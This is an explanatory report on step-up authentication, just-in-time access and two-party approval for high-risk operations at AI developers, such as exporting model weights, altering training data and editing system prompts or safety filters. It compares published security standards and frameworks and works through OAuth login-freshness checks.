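# Step-up authentication and just-in-time access for high-risk AI operations

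## What step-up checks and temporary access do

Step-up authentication requires someone who has already logged in to give fresher or stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action. With just-in-time access, a person or program requests permission for a stated purpose, and the system withdraws it automatically after a set time. Large technology companies use both to guard customer data and the controls of running services. AI developers have begun to apply them to actions involving trained models, such as copying a model.

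### One request, from login to log entry

Suppose an engineer at an AI company logs in at nine in the morning with a password and a security key, a small device that answers a login prompt when its owner touches it. At three in the afternoon the engineer asks to copy a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model saved during training, out of protected storage and into a separate cluster where a testing team works. (The company and the times are fictional. The sequence of steps is not.)

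The storage service recognises the login but rejects the request, because checkpoints require a login no more than five minutes old and this one is six hours old. A service can set such rules for each request. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way for the service to signal that a login is too weak or too old for a request, and to specify what would be sufficient. The engineer completes the step-up check by touching the security key again, which takes a few seconds.

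The engineer then fills in a form, giving as the reason the number of the ticket in which the testing team requested the checkpoint. A ticket number is more useful than free text because software can look it up. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, describes how a support worker who views a customer's payment details can cite a case number, so that a program can check whether the details belong to the customer who opened the case. A similar program could check whether the checkpoint in the ticket matches the one in the request.

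A colleague then sees who is asking, for what and why, and approves the request. This is two-party control, which requires a second authorised person to agree to an action. Much of its value depends on how narrow the request is. A colleague who approves "copy this checkpoint to that cluster" knows what will happen, but approving "administrator access to storage" allows anything an administrator can do. Barrett and colleagues recommend narrow requests wherever possible and see a use for broad ones in very unusual jobs that nobody has built a procedure for.

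The system now issues an ephemeral credential, which stops working after minutes or hours. In this case, the credential is an access token, a digital pass that software presents to a service to show what it may do. The token allows the copying program to read one checkpoint and write it to one destination for one hour. The copy takes about 15 minutes. After the hour, the token stops working and the engineer can again only request checkpoints, not read them, but the copy stays in the testing cluster.

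The storage system keeps a log entry with the engineer's name, the approver's name, the ticket, the exact checkpoint, the destination and the times. An investigator could not work out what someone did from an entry recording only that they opened an interactive session on a storage machine. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many tools that record such sessions.

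Anthropic has a very similar system for its own models, and OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to unreleased models, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

### Identity, permission and how long a login lasts

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person may do. A session is the period during which a service continues to accept a login. The engineer's afternoon shows how these differ, though people often confuse them. The engineer had authenticated properly that morning, but by three o'clock the service had no recent evidence that the same person was at the keyboard. The engineer also needed a colleague's authorization to copy a checkpoint, whatever the time of day.

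NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, describes sessions as preferable to continual presentation of credentials because people who face constant prompts find workarounds. After a login, the service and the user's browser share a secret, and possession of that secret maintains the session. A thief who copies the secret can therefore usually take over the session without learning the password.

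To contain this, NIST uses two timeouts. An inactivity timeout ends a session after the user has done nothing for a set period, and an overall timeout ends it after a fixed period regardless of activity. Logging in again resets both. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* advise customers to end sessions at least once a day. A daily limit is sensible for ordinary work, but a nine o'clock login would still be valid at three, as would a stolen copy of it, so checkpoints have a separate five-minute rule.

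An access token also has its own lifetime and may remain valid long after the session has ended and the user has left. Logging a person out therefore does not necessarily stop the software that was acting for them. For the same reason, NIST forbids services to treat a token by itself as a sign that the user is present.

A nightly backup or a training job runs under a service account, an identity used by software instead of a person, so nobody is there to answer a step-up prompt by touching a security key. Temporary access still works for these accounts. Google Cloud suggests letting service accounts and the identities of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools and services) take on a role only when a task needs it.

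These controls replace standing privilege, which is permission an account holds all the time, whether or not anyone is using it. If an engineer needs to read checkpoints for one hour a month, standing privilege lets the account read them for all of the roughly 720 hours in that month, and an intruder who takes over the account can too. Just-in-time access cuts the 720 hours to one. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since an intruder who controls the account can also file a request, and protection then depends on the fresh login and the colleague's approval. Even so, Barrett and colleagues propose that nobody should have permanent access to read a company's most sensitive data, and Google Cloud denies its own personnel access to its systems by default.

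The parts of this design are decades old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions needed for the job. They also favoured locks that need two keys, citing bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons, and used the word "prescript" for a rule that brings in "human judgment about the need for access" before anyone gets it. Around 1980, Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote sudo at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to the Sudo project's *A Brief History of Sudo*. Sudo lets an ordinary user of a Unix computer run a command with an administrator's powers. It prompts for a password and then, by default, does not prompt again for five minutes, according to the project's manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*.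 Sudo therefore combines a step-up check with an expiring permission, and Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, count it among the models for controlling AI agents. Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* applied the two-key rule to AI development.

### What an intruder gains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A thief could put the model on outside machines, where, as Anthropic points out, the developer's monitoring and safeguards no longer apply. Changing every password in the company afterwards would not remove the thief's copy. An intruder could also alter the weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Replacing a stored checkpoint with a doctored one changes the behaviour of whatever the company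 later builds or runs from it. Nobody would spot the change by reading the file, because it is a very long list of numbers.

Training data is the text, images and other records a model learns from. Someone who copies it in bulk gets a collection that may have been expensive to assemble, along with any private information in it. Someone who alters it can influence a model that has not been trained yet, for instance by adding examples that teach an unwanted response to a particular phrase. The harm would then appear only after a training run, perhaps months later, when the edit is one of a great many.

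Production configuration covers the settings that govern a deployed model: its system prompt (the standing instructions for every conversation), its safety filters, the routing of requests to models, and the rules on who may use it. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from the system a developer builds by adding an interface, data pipelines and safety filters, and notes that systems built on the same model can carry quite different risks. An intruder who can edit the configuration can therefore make a fairly safe system dangerous without touching the weights. Changing one line might switch off a filter for every user at once. An intruder who can only read the configuration gains less, mainly hints about how to get round the filters. A bad edit is easier to repair than a theft, because staff can restore the old settings once they notice.

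### Stolen accounts, dishonest employees and honest mistakes

Barrett and colleagues ask engineers to imagine what damage they could do if they wanted to do harm, and the worst mistake they could make while meaning well. They also consider the employee who falls for a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their login. The steps of the afternoon's request protect against these three threats to very different degrees.

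| Step | Stolen account | Dishonest employee | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh login | Blocks a thief who has the session but not the security key | No obstacle | No help |
| Stated reason | The thief needs a plausible one | Puts a false statement on record | A mismatch with the ticket may show up |
| Colleague's approval | The thief must fool or compromise a second person | The employee must fool or recruit a second person | A second reader may catch the error |
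| Narrow, short-lived credential | Less to steal, for less time | Confines direct access to what the colleague approved | A wrong file name fails; forgotten permissions lapse |
| Log entry | Helps staff trace the theft | Deters, and supports an investigation | Shows what needs repair |

The fresh login gives the most protection against a stolen account. A thief who has the engineer's password, or the secret that keeps the morning's session alive, still can't touch the security key in the engineer's pocket. But malicious software on the engineer's own laptop can wait until the engineer passes the check and then use the result. A second approver helps, since the thief must now get past two people, though perhaps less than it appears to. Barrett and colleagues observe that approvers in a large organisation usually work on the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can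 break into one may be able to break into several.

The dishonest employee passes the fresh login easily, because both the identity and the key are genuine. Stronger proof of identity would not help. The colleague's approval is the first real obstacle, but an engineer may find it hard to refuse a manager or someone standing beside the desk. Barrett and colleagues consider an approval system of little value unless people are able to say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

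It is unclear how well these measures protect against insiders who are eligible to request access. Anthropic uses temporary, approved access, but when it reported on its security controls in 2025, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its standard covers. It defined them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. The engineer in the example fits that definition, so Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop a determined employee in that position.

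Honest mistakes are probably more common. The engineer might pick the wrong checkpoint, or type the address of a storage area that outsiders can read. A fresh login doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the right person is making them. A colleague reading the request might notice, and a token that works only for one checkpoint and one destination blocks many mistakes, unless the mistake was already in the request the colleague approved. Expiry helps when a script left over from an old job runs again, because the script no longer has access that people have forgotten they granted.

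Expiry limits how long access is open, but not what someone does in that time. A one-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over 13 minutes to cross a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, so someone with an hour's access could make four complete copies. Shortening the hour to fifteen minutes would still leave time for one copy, which is all a thief needs. The token also doesn't control the copy once it reaches the testing cluster, where other people and programs may be able to read it.

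## Which AI operations warrant an extra check

The engineer who copied a checkpoint needed a fresh login, a colleague's approval and a token that lasted an hour. The same engineer probably did a hundred other things that day, such as asking a model a question or opening a training file, and a company that required those steps for all of them would get little work done. To choose which operations need the extra steps, a company can consider whether staff can undo the operation, how much harm one use can do, how often people need it, and how soon someone would notice misuse.

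### The four criteria

Whether an operation warrants an extra check depends on how much of the harm goes away when staff reverse it. Once someone has stolen a copy of a model's weights, staff can't undo the theft. The American research organisation RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly. Staff can easily restore an altered system prompt, but they can't take back the answers users received while the altered version was in use.

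An extra check guards one use of an operation at a time, so harm has to be judged per use. A single weight export can hand over the product of an entire training effort, while a single question to a model yields one answer. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The harm also depends on the model, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of weights that a developer has already published.

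Frequency matters because approvers become less careful when they see many requests. Suppose an approver handles fifty requests a day, or 12,500 over a year of 250 working days, and one of them is malicious. Spending two minutes on each request would take an hour and forty minutes a day, and on nearly every day it would turn up nothing. Most people in that job would soon click "approve" without reading. If requests came once a week instead, the malicious one would be one in fifty, and each request would be unusual enough for the approver to wonder why it had arrived.

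These numbers are invented, and fifty is not a measured threshold. But NIST's observation that people find workarounds when they face constant login prompts suggests a similar problem. Fresh logins also become less effective with repetition, though more slowly, because touching a security key takes seconds and needs nobody else. An engineer who touches the key forty times a day stops checking which request triggered the prompt, and malicious software on the laptop can then slip in its own request.

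The time it takes to notice misuse varies widely. A crude edit to a system prompt can bring complaints within minutes. Stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing, and the effects of doctored training data may not appear for months. Changes to logging delay the detection of every other kind of misuse.

The criteria can conflict. An operation that is irreversible and very harmful needs a check beforehand even if staff would notice misuse within a minute, because by then the harm is done. If staff can undo an operation, quick detection partly replaces a check. The more often an operation happens, the lighter its check must be for people to keep taking it seriously. A heavier check therefore won't help much if a dangerous operation happens all day. The company has to redesign the operation so that the common version is harmless and only a rare version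 needs approval.

### Ten operations compared

The table uses four levels of check: none, step-up, step-up with timed access, and two-party control. Each level includes the ones before it, and "none" still requires an ordinary login, ordinary permissions and a log entry. When an automated job performs the operation, the check applies to the person who starts or changes the job.

*Own analysis. The ratings are judgements about a typical developer of large models and do not come from a published standard.*

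| Operation | Can staff undo it? | Harm from one use | How often | How soon staff notice misuse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference (running a model to get an answer) | No, but one answer is a small thing | Low | Constantly | Minutes to days | None |
| Sampling training data (viewing a few hundred records) | No | Low | Many times a day | Perhaps never | None, up to a daily cap |
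| Loading weights into an approved job | Yes, by stopping the job | Low if the job can't write the weights out | Many times a day | Hours | Step-up |
| Bulk copying of a dataset | No | Medium; high for private records | Weekly | Perhaps never | Step-up with timed access |
| Altering a dataset | Yes, until a model trains on it | Medium to high | Daily | Months | Step-up with timed access |
| Weight export | No | Very high | Weekly or less | Perhaps never | Two-party control |
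| Editing a system prompt in production | Mostly, within minutes | Medium to high | A few times a week | Minutes if crude, weeks if subtle | Two-party control |
| Lowering a safety filter's threshold, so that it blocks less | The setting, but not the answers it let through | High | Monthly | Days to weeks | Two-party control |
| Changing access rules or logging | The setting, but not the missing records | High, because it opens the way to other misuse | Weekly | Perhaps never | Two-party control |
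| Using a signing or decryption key by hand | No | Very high | Rarely | Perhaps never | Two-party control |

Weight export clearly warrants an extra check, while inference clearly does not. Developers handle harmful questions with filters and usage limits, and nobody could approve millions of questions by hand. Sensible companies might disagree about most of the other rows.

**Sampling training data.** Researchers look at samples all day to find out why a model behaves oddly, and a few hundred records reveal very little. But without a cap, someone could slowly copy the dataset through repeated sampling. Viewing 300 records fifty times a day adds up to 3.75 million in a working year. Requests above the cap should count as bulk copying. For datasets that contain private information, a step-up check makes sense even for small samples.

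**Loading weights into an approved job.** A large developer's servers load weights every time they restart, usually with nobody present, so requiring a colleague to approve each load is impractical. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to the full weights, so developers can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. The job reads the weights, and the engineer sees only the job's results. The riskiest step is then approving the job's code, which happens once and should require two people. After that, a fresh login from whoever starts the job is enough, and one login can cover an hour of launches. This works only if nobody can change the code after approval, because an engineer who could change it could make the job export the weights.

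**Copying a dataset in bulk** is as irreversible as copying weights, and staff are no more likely to notice it. It gets a lighter check here because a thief gains less. RAND observes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so other people can get much of it too. A thief who wants a model also still has to pay for the training. That reasoning doesn't apply to customers' conversations, medical records or expensive material written by specialists, so a company should treat those like weights and require two people.

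**Altering a dataset.** A harmful change can go unnoticed for months, which is a reason to require a second person's approval. But engineers clean, filter and relabel data every day, so approving each change would interrupt routine work. A company can let one person make changes under timed access and require a second approval only when someone freezes a version for a training run. This happens rarely, and the approval covers all changes since the last approved version. The check is still weak for a large dataset because nobody can read a billion records. The approver depends on a summary of the changes, and a small number of harmful examples may not stand out in it.

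**Editing a system prompt.** This warrants two-party control as well as a step-up check, because an edit can reach every user at once. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok affected its public answers. Two-party control also catches more here than elsewhere, because a prompt is ordinary text. A colleague can read the change in a minute and understand most of what it will do, which isn't true of a dataset or a file of weights. A step-up check alone would still be defensible, since staff can restore the old text in minutes and teams revise prompts often. Prompts in a test environment don't need two-party control.

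Loosening a safety filter needs a second person's approval, because it may let through harmful answers that nobody reports. Tightening a filter can block harmless questions, but users will complain and staff can reverse the change. One employee with a fresh login should therefore be able to tighten a filter without a colleague's approval, for example during an attack at night.

**Changing access rules or logging.** Step-up authentication is enough for routine changes, such as giving a new colleague access to a team's ordinary files. Changing who may approve weight exports needs a stronger check, because a person who can edit the list of approvers alone can add an accomplice and then satisfy the two-party rule for exports. The check on changing a rule should therefore be at least as strong as the check the rule imposes. Changes to logging should be treated the same way, since an intruder who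 can switch it off can keep later actions from being recorded.

**Using a key.** Encrypted weights are useless without the decryption key, so using that key is equivalent to reading the weights. A signing key proves that a program or model file came from the company, so a thief who uses it once can make an altered checkpoint pass as genuine. Servers routinely use such keys automatically, within fixed procedures. The table's last row covers a person using one outside those procedures, which should be rare enough for two people to review each use carefully.

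### What RAND's security levels cover

RAND's 2024 report draws partly on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It ranks a developer's defences on five security levels by the attackers they could probably stop: amateurs at level 1, opportunistic professionals at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, standard operations by the most capable cyber institutions at level 4, and those institutions' top-priority operations at level 5. The levels have become a common yardstick, and *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers' safety policies, sets the goals of level 3 as a minimum.

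All five levels concern the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND says it focuses on weights because they are valuable, combining the results of expensive computing, data and research, and because they are easier to protect than some alternatives. A model's architecture, the structure that developers choose before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and more people need to know it. Weights can take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent.

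RAND acknowledges that training data and protection against tampering also matter, but its report doesn't cover them. A developer could therefore reach a high security level without any rule about who may edit a system prompt. The omission is reasonable in a report about theft, but it limits what a company can claim based on its level.

### The SL5 draft leaves the list to each company

Level 5 now has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to let AI companies reach that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It describes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which gives each control a code. Two-party control, which NIST calls dual authorization, is AC-3(2).

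NIST's AC-3(2) requires organisations to enforce dual authorization, meaning approval by two people, for "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other actions". Thiergart and colleagues also let each organisation choose these operations, but emphasise those that involve covered models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. Covered models are those that pass capability thresholds, which the organisation also sets.

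This freedom is reasonable because companies arrange their systems differently and a fixed list would soon be out of date. In its notes on the control, NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response, as in the example of the safety filter at three in the morning. But a company could enter a single operation in the blank and still say that it applies AC-3(2).

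The draft is firmer about who the second person should be. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Requirements grow with the level:

- Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring.
- SenL-3 adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs.
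- SenL-4 adds notice of travel and an acknowledgement of dual authorization. From this level up, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them.
- SenL-5 adds special protocols for custodians and restrictions after they leave the company.

The company repeats its background screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in dual authorization for weight operations.

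A company needs both the sensitivity levels, which classify people, and the table above, which classifies operations. Careful screening lowers the chance that a custodian is dishonest, but Thiergart and colleagues consider private companies' screening inherently limited and give this as a reason for requiring two people. The custodian rule could also run into the frequency problem. If every loading of weights into a job counted as a weight operation, custodians would spend their days approving routine work. The draft allows only tested and signed code to run inside its weight enclaves, the isolated networks that hold covered models, so custodians could approve the code instead of each load.

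The draft covers training data at length, but mostly data that arrives from outside. New data must wait in a separate staging area until automated screening has checked it for attempts to corrupt a model, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. These measures would do little about an employee who edits data that has already passed screening. The draft has no specific rule for system prompts or filter thresholds, although a company could add them under AC-3(2).

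This first version doesn't require a second approver for prompt changes, partly because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. A company can introduce a second approver in a few weeks.

### OpenAI and the European code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls among its protections for unreleased weights. Its examples of access controls are multi-factor authentication (a login with at least two kinds of proof), multi-party approval and detailed logging. The framework doesn't specify which uses of the weights require multi-party approval, so exporting them and loading them into a routine job could fall under the same rule or different ones.

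In its framework, OpenAI lists training data as a critical asset alongside weights and customer data, but describes no specific check for copying or changing it. It also gives no approval rule for system prompts, safety filters or other production settings. OpenAI calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so it may well have such rules internally, but outsiders can't tell from the framework.

The document is also OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, and its security headings closely follow the code's. That code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

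The code's security appendix is the most exact of these documents on how to store and handle weights. A developer must:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights;
- receive an alert when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and into memory that does not persist;
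- explicitly authorise each person and program with access, enforce this through multi-factor authentication, and check it at least every six months.

The appendix does not require just-in-time access or a second person's approval for anything. An engineer who needs weights for one afternoon could keep permission until the next six-monthly check without breaking the rule. The appendix does call for limits on how many people have less protected access, and for background checks on anyone who might obtain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. The background checks are the closest it comes to a safeguard on changing access rules.

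The appendix calls for checking training data for signs of tampering. Such checks can detect an alteration after someone has made it, but they don't determine who is allowed to make one.

The duties also stop where a theft would no longer matter much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, and a model less capable than one already available for download is exempt. By the harm criterion, this is reasonable for weight export but less so for changes, because an intruder could still alter a chatbot's system prompt and filters for every user, even if the chatbot runs on a modest or openly published model.

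### NIST pays more attention to configuration

NIST is adapting its general catalogue to AI through a series of voluntary overlays, which select controls for a particular use and add guidance on applying them. The most detailed so far is a January 2026 discussion draft on predictive AI, meaning models that forecast outcomes such as machine failures or the success of job applicants. NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and recommends analysing the effects of changes to software and data pipelines. It also proposes controls on how an organisation approves changes and who may make them.

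The draft applies least privilege to people, services and AI agents. It suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline and inference service, and service accounts that can access only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. That would stop a job that needs one dataset from copying all the others, without prompting anyone. The proposed controls do not include dual authorization, though NIST describes the list as incomplete.

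NIST is preparing a separate overlay for AI developers, which would be the natural place for rules on weight export. It planned to publish the predictive AI overlay for public comment by mid-2026 and to complete the series in 2027. The project was renamed in October 2026, and its web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January draft as the latest overlay text as of its 20 October update. The page lists training data, weights and configuration settings together as components to protect.

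### Do weights get more attention than data and settings?

In four of the five documents they do, and by a wide margin.

| Document | Weights | Training data | Production configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | The whole subject | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Two-party control with a top-level custodian | Screening of data from outside | Approved software only near the weights; no specific rule for prompts or filters |
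| OpenAI | Encryption, monitoring, and multi-party approval as an example | Named as a critical asset | No approval rule |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Register of copies, encryption, access checks every six months | Checks for tampering | No rule in the security appendix |
| NIST | Minimum access to model files | Minimum access to datasets, and monitoring | Analysis and control of changes |

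The three parts of the European appendix on unreleased weights, access to those weights and insider threats list fourteen objectives. By a rough count, twelve concern weights, one concerns training data, one concerns staff awareness, and none concern system prompts or safety filters.

Some of this imbalance is justified, since the first two criteria rank weight export highest. General security standards also already cover changes to software settings. NIST's overlays assume that an organisation has its ordinary controls in place, and Thiergart and colleagues intend theirs to add to existing government requirements. An AI document that doesn't mention prompt changes may be relying on rules written for all software.

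But ordinary rules for software changes may not require approval for editing a line in a system prompt or a number in a filter. Staff may be able to edit either through an internal web page without touching the program's code. A developer could meet every measure in the European code's security appendix and still let a single employee loosen a filter for all users, because the appendix doesn't specify who may weaken the adequate safeguards that the European code requires elsewhere.

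## How a service demands a fresh login

When the engineer asked for a checkpoint at 3 p.m., the storage service rejected the login because it was six hours old. The refusal has to include what kind of login the service would accept, or the engineer's software could only report an error. RFC 9470, a standard by Bertocci and Campbell, defines the format of that message. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used system for issuing access tokens.

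The copying tool on the engineer's laptop requests the weights from the storage service that holds them. A login server checks the engineer's security key and issues tokens.

### The exchange step by step

1. The copying tool sends its request with the token from the morning.
2. The storage service refuses and describes the login it requires.
3. The tool opens the login server's page in the engineer's browser and passes on the requirement.
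4. The engineer touches the security key, and the login server issues a new token that records this login.
5. The tool repeats the request with the new token.
6. The storage service checks the record and lets the request go forward to the colleague who approves it.

The refusal in step 2 might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
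  error_description="Log in again with a security key",
  acr_values="hardware-key", max_age="300"
```

401 is the web's general code for a request without acceptable authentication, and the error name identifies the login as the problem. The `max_age` field gives the maximum time, in seconds, since the person last responded to a login prompt. The `acr_values` field lists the acceptable kinds of login in order of preference. "Hardware-key" is an invented label, and the storage service and the login server must agree beforehand on what it means.

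After the engineer touches the key, the new token contains these fields, among others:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "aud": "weight-storage",
  "scope": "checkpoint-request",
  "iat": 1796223621,
  "exp": 1796224221,
  "auth_time": 1796223620,
  "acr": "hardware-key"
}
```

The times count seconds from the start of 1970. Here `auth_time` is 20 seconds past three o'clock on 2 December 2026, while the morning's token had 1796202000, which is nine o'clock. If the repeated request arrives at 1796223625, the storage service subtracts `auth_time` and gets a login age of five seconds, under the 300-second limit. It then compares `acr` with the kinds of login it accepts. The token expires after ten minutes (`exp`), so between the fifth and tenth minutes it is still valid, but the login is too old for a checkpoint request.

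Software can often renew a token without involving the user. Renewal leaves `auth_time` and `acr` unchanged, so if the user logged in at nine o'clock, a tool that has renewed its token all day still has a token with that login time. If the token is a string the service can't read, the service can ask the login server for the same two fields.

### Why the storage service decides

At nine o'clock the login server could identify the user, the program and the general permissions, but it couldn't predict that the engineer would request an unreleased model's checkpoint six hours later. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of an online shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain value, and works out that value by its own method. Requiring everyone to use the strongest login each morning wouldn't solve the problem, because that login would be six hours old by three o'clock.

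Another reason, according to NIST, is that the login server and the service run separate sessions, so the login server's session may still be open when the service requires a new login. The login server could then confirm the engineer's identity again without prompting them to log in. NIST therefore makes the service the authority on whether a new login meets its requirements.

The refusal can leak information. If the storage service demands a security key only from certain accounts, an outsider who sees the refusals may learn which employees are worth phishing. The service can reduce this risk by checking that a token is genuine before describing what it requires, although the standard allows it to skip that check.

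### Age is a binding limit, strength is a request

*OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), the specification that adds identity checks to OAuth, sets different rules for the two requirements. If more than `max_age` seconds have passed since the last login, the login server must try to log the person in again, and it must report `auth_time`. But `acr_values` is only a preference, so the server may accept a weaker login and report the weaker `acr`. According to Authlete's developer guide to the feature, the server returns no error unless the request marks the strength as "essential", which takes a different parameter.

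Bertocci and Campbell's standard tightens this for step-up checks. It says that a login server should treat the requested strength as necessary and return the error `unmet_authentication_requirements` if it can't provide it. Otherwise the copying tool might repeatedly collect tokens that the storage service rejects. In internet standards, though, "should" allows exceptions.

The age limit isn't secure by itself either, because the tool's request to the login server passes through the user's browser. *Re-Authentication and Step-Up Authentication*, a developer guide from the business software company Visma, warns that users can remove the parameters there. The login server would then receive no age limit and could issue a token based on the morning's session. Another parameter, `prompt=login`, requests a new login without setting an age. Auth0, a login provider, recommends `max_age` because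 the resulting `auth_time` lets an application confirm that the login took place.

The storage service therefore has to check every checkpoint request itself. It should:

- confirm that the token is genuine, is meant for this service and hasn't expired;
- reject a token that has no `auth_time`, or one more than 300 seconds old;
- reject a token whose `acr` is missing or isn't on the service's own list.

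Clocks on different computers disagree slightly, so Sakimura and colleagues allow some leeway, usually up to a few minutes, when software checks whether a token has expired. Applying three minutes of leeway to the age check would turn a five-minute limit into an eight-minute one.

### What a five-minute window leaves open

Suppose an intruder has hijacked the engineer's session with the login server, and the engineer touches the key at 15:00:20. The intruder can now obtain tokens that carry the new login time, and checkpoint requests made with them will pass the age check until 15:05:20. An intruder who takes over the session at 15:03:20 has two minutes to make such requests. A thief with only a copy of the morning's token gains nothing from the new login, because that token still records a nine o'clock login.

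The morning login also opens a window if the engineer used the security key for it. With two logins in an eight-hour day, a hijacked session can pass the check for ten minutes out of 480, or about 2% of the time. This is a large reduction for an intruder who arrives at a random moment, but it does little against malicious software that waits for a login, since sending a request takes a second or less. The limit also applies only when a request starts, so a copy that begins inside the window can continue after it closes.

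A shorter window means more prompts. Prapty and Tsudik (2026) found in *DuoLungo* that people took an average of 7.8 seconds to approve a login on their phones. The table uses that figure for an engineer who makes twelve checkpoint requests, one every four minutes.

*Own calculation. It ignores the few seconds between a login and the request that follows.*

| `max_age` | Prompts | Time spent on prompts | Total time a hijacked session could pass |
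|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 12 | 94 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 6 | 47 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 900 seconds | 3 | 23 seconds | 45 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 1 | 8 seconds | 60 minutes |

Shortening the window from five minutes to one doubles the prompts and cuts the exposed time by 60%. Malicious software that waits for a login succeeds in every row, so the extra prompts don't protect against it. The company would do better to let the engineer list all twelve checkpoints in one request, which needs one prompt and works with a one-minute window.

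### How often people have to log in, and how they respond

The current edition of NIST's guidelines, revision 4, appeared in July 2025. The *Authentication Assurance Levels* chapter defines three levels of login strength, AAL1 to AAL3, and limits how long a session at each level may last.

| Level | What the login needs | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
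| AAL2 | Two factors | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off its device | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

At the middle level, the previous edition required a new login every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity, according to the copy in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*. Revision 4 doubled both limits and made them recommendations.

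These limits apply to whole sessions, so a company that follows them still needs its own rule for checkpoints. Commercial products can enforce such a rule. For example, a Google Cloud gateway can require a new login to a protected application after a set period.

Pennarun (2025) argues in *Frequent reauth doesn't make you more secure* that companies should stop making people log in on a timer and instead check that they are present right before a sensitive action. A limit of seven or thirty days is too long to stop a hijacker but short enough to annoy everyone else. Frequent logins also give attackers more chances to steal a password, and a locked screen already protects a laptop whose owner has walked away. Pennarun wrote this for Tailscale, which sells such checks, and offers no measurements. The argument about timing is still sound, and the table above supports it, since a prompt tied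 to the action adds little work if the action is rare.

Prapty and Tsudik do provide measurements for a system that sends a prompt to the user's phone after each correct password. They studied nine months of logs from 2,559 people, nearly all students, at the University of California, Irvine. Their average of 7.8 seconds excludes the slowest 5% of successful logins, and including them raises it to 9.3 seconds.

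About 4.35% of login attempts failed after the user entered the correct password. Timeouts caused 85% of these failures, and in a follow-up survey most locked-out users said they didn't have their phone with them. Users pressed "deny" only 42 times. At a similar failure rate, roughly one checkpoint request in 23 at an AI developer would stall for reasons unrelated to security, so staff need a spare key or another approved way to log in, or they will press for exceptions.

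Of the 57 survey respondents, 74% were fine with the prompts or accepted them as a minor inconvenience, and 7% wanted them gone. Most found the system easy but annoying. Those who called it annoying had spent about as long on each prompt as those who didn't, so slow prompts did not explain the annoyance. Some respondents complained about having to log in several times a day. But most used the system only once or twice a day, so the survey is weak evidence of how an engineer who sees forty prompts a day would react.

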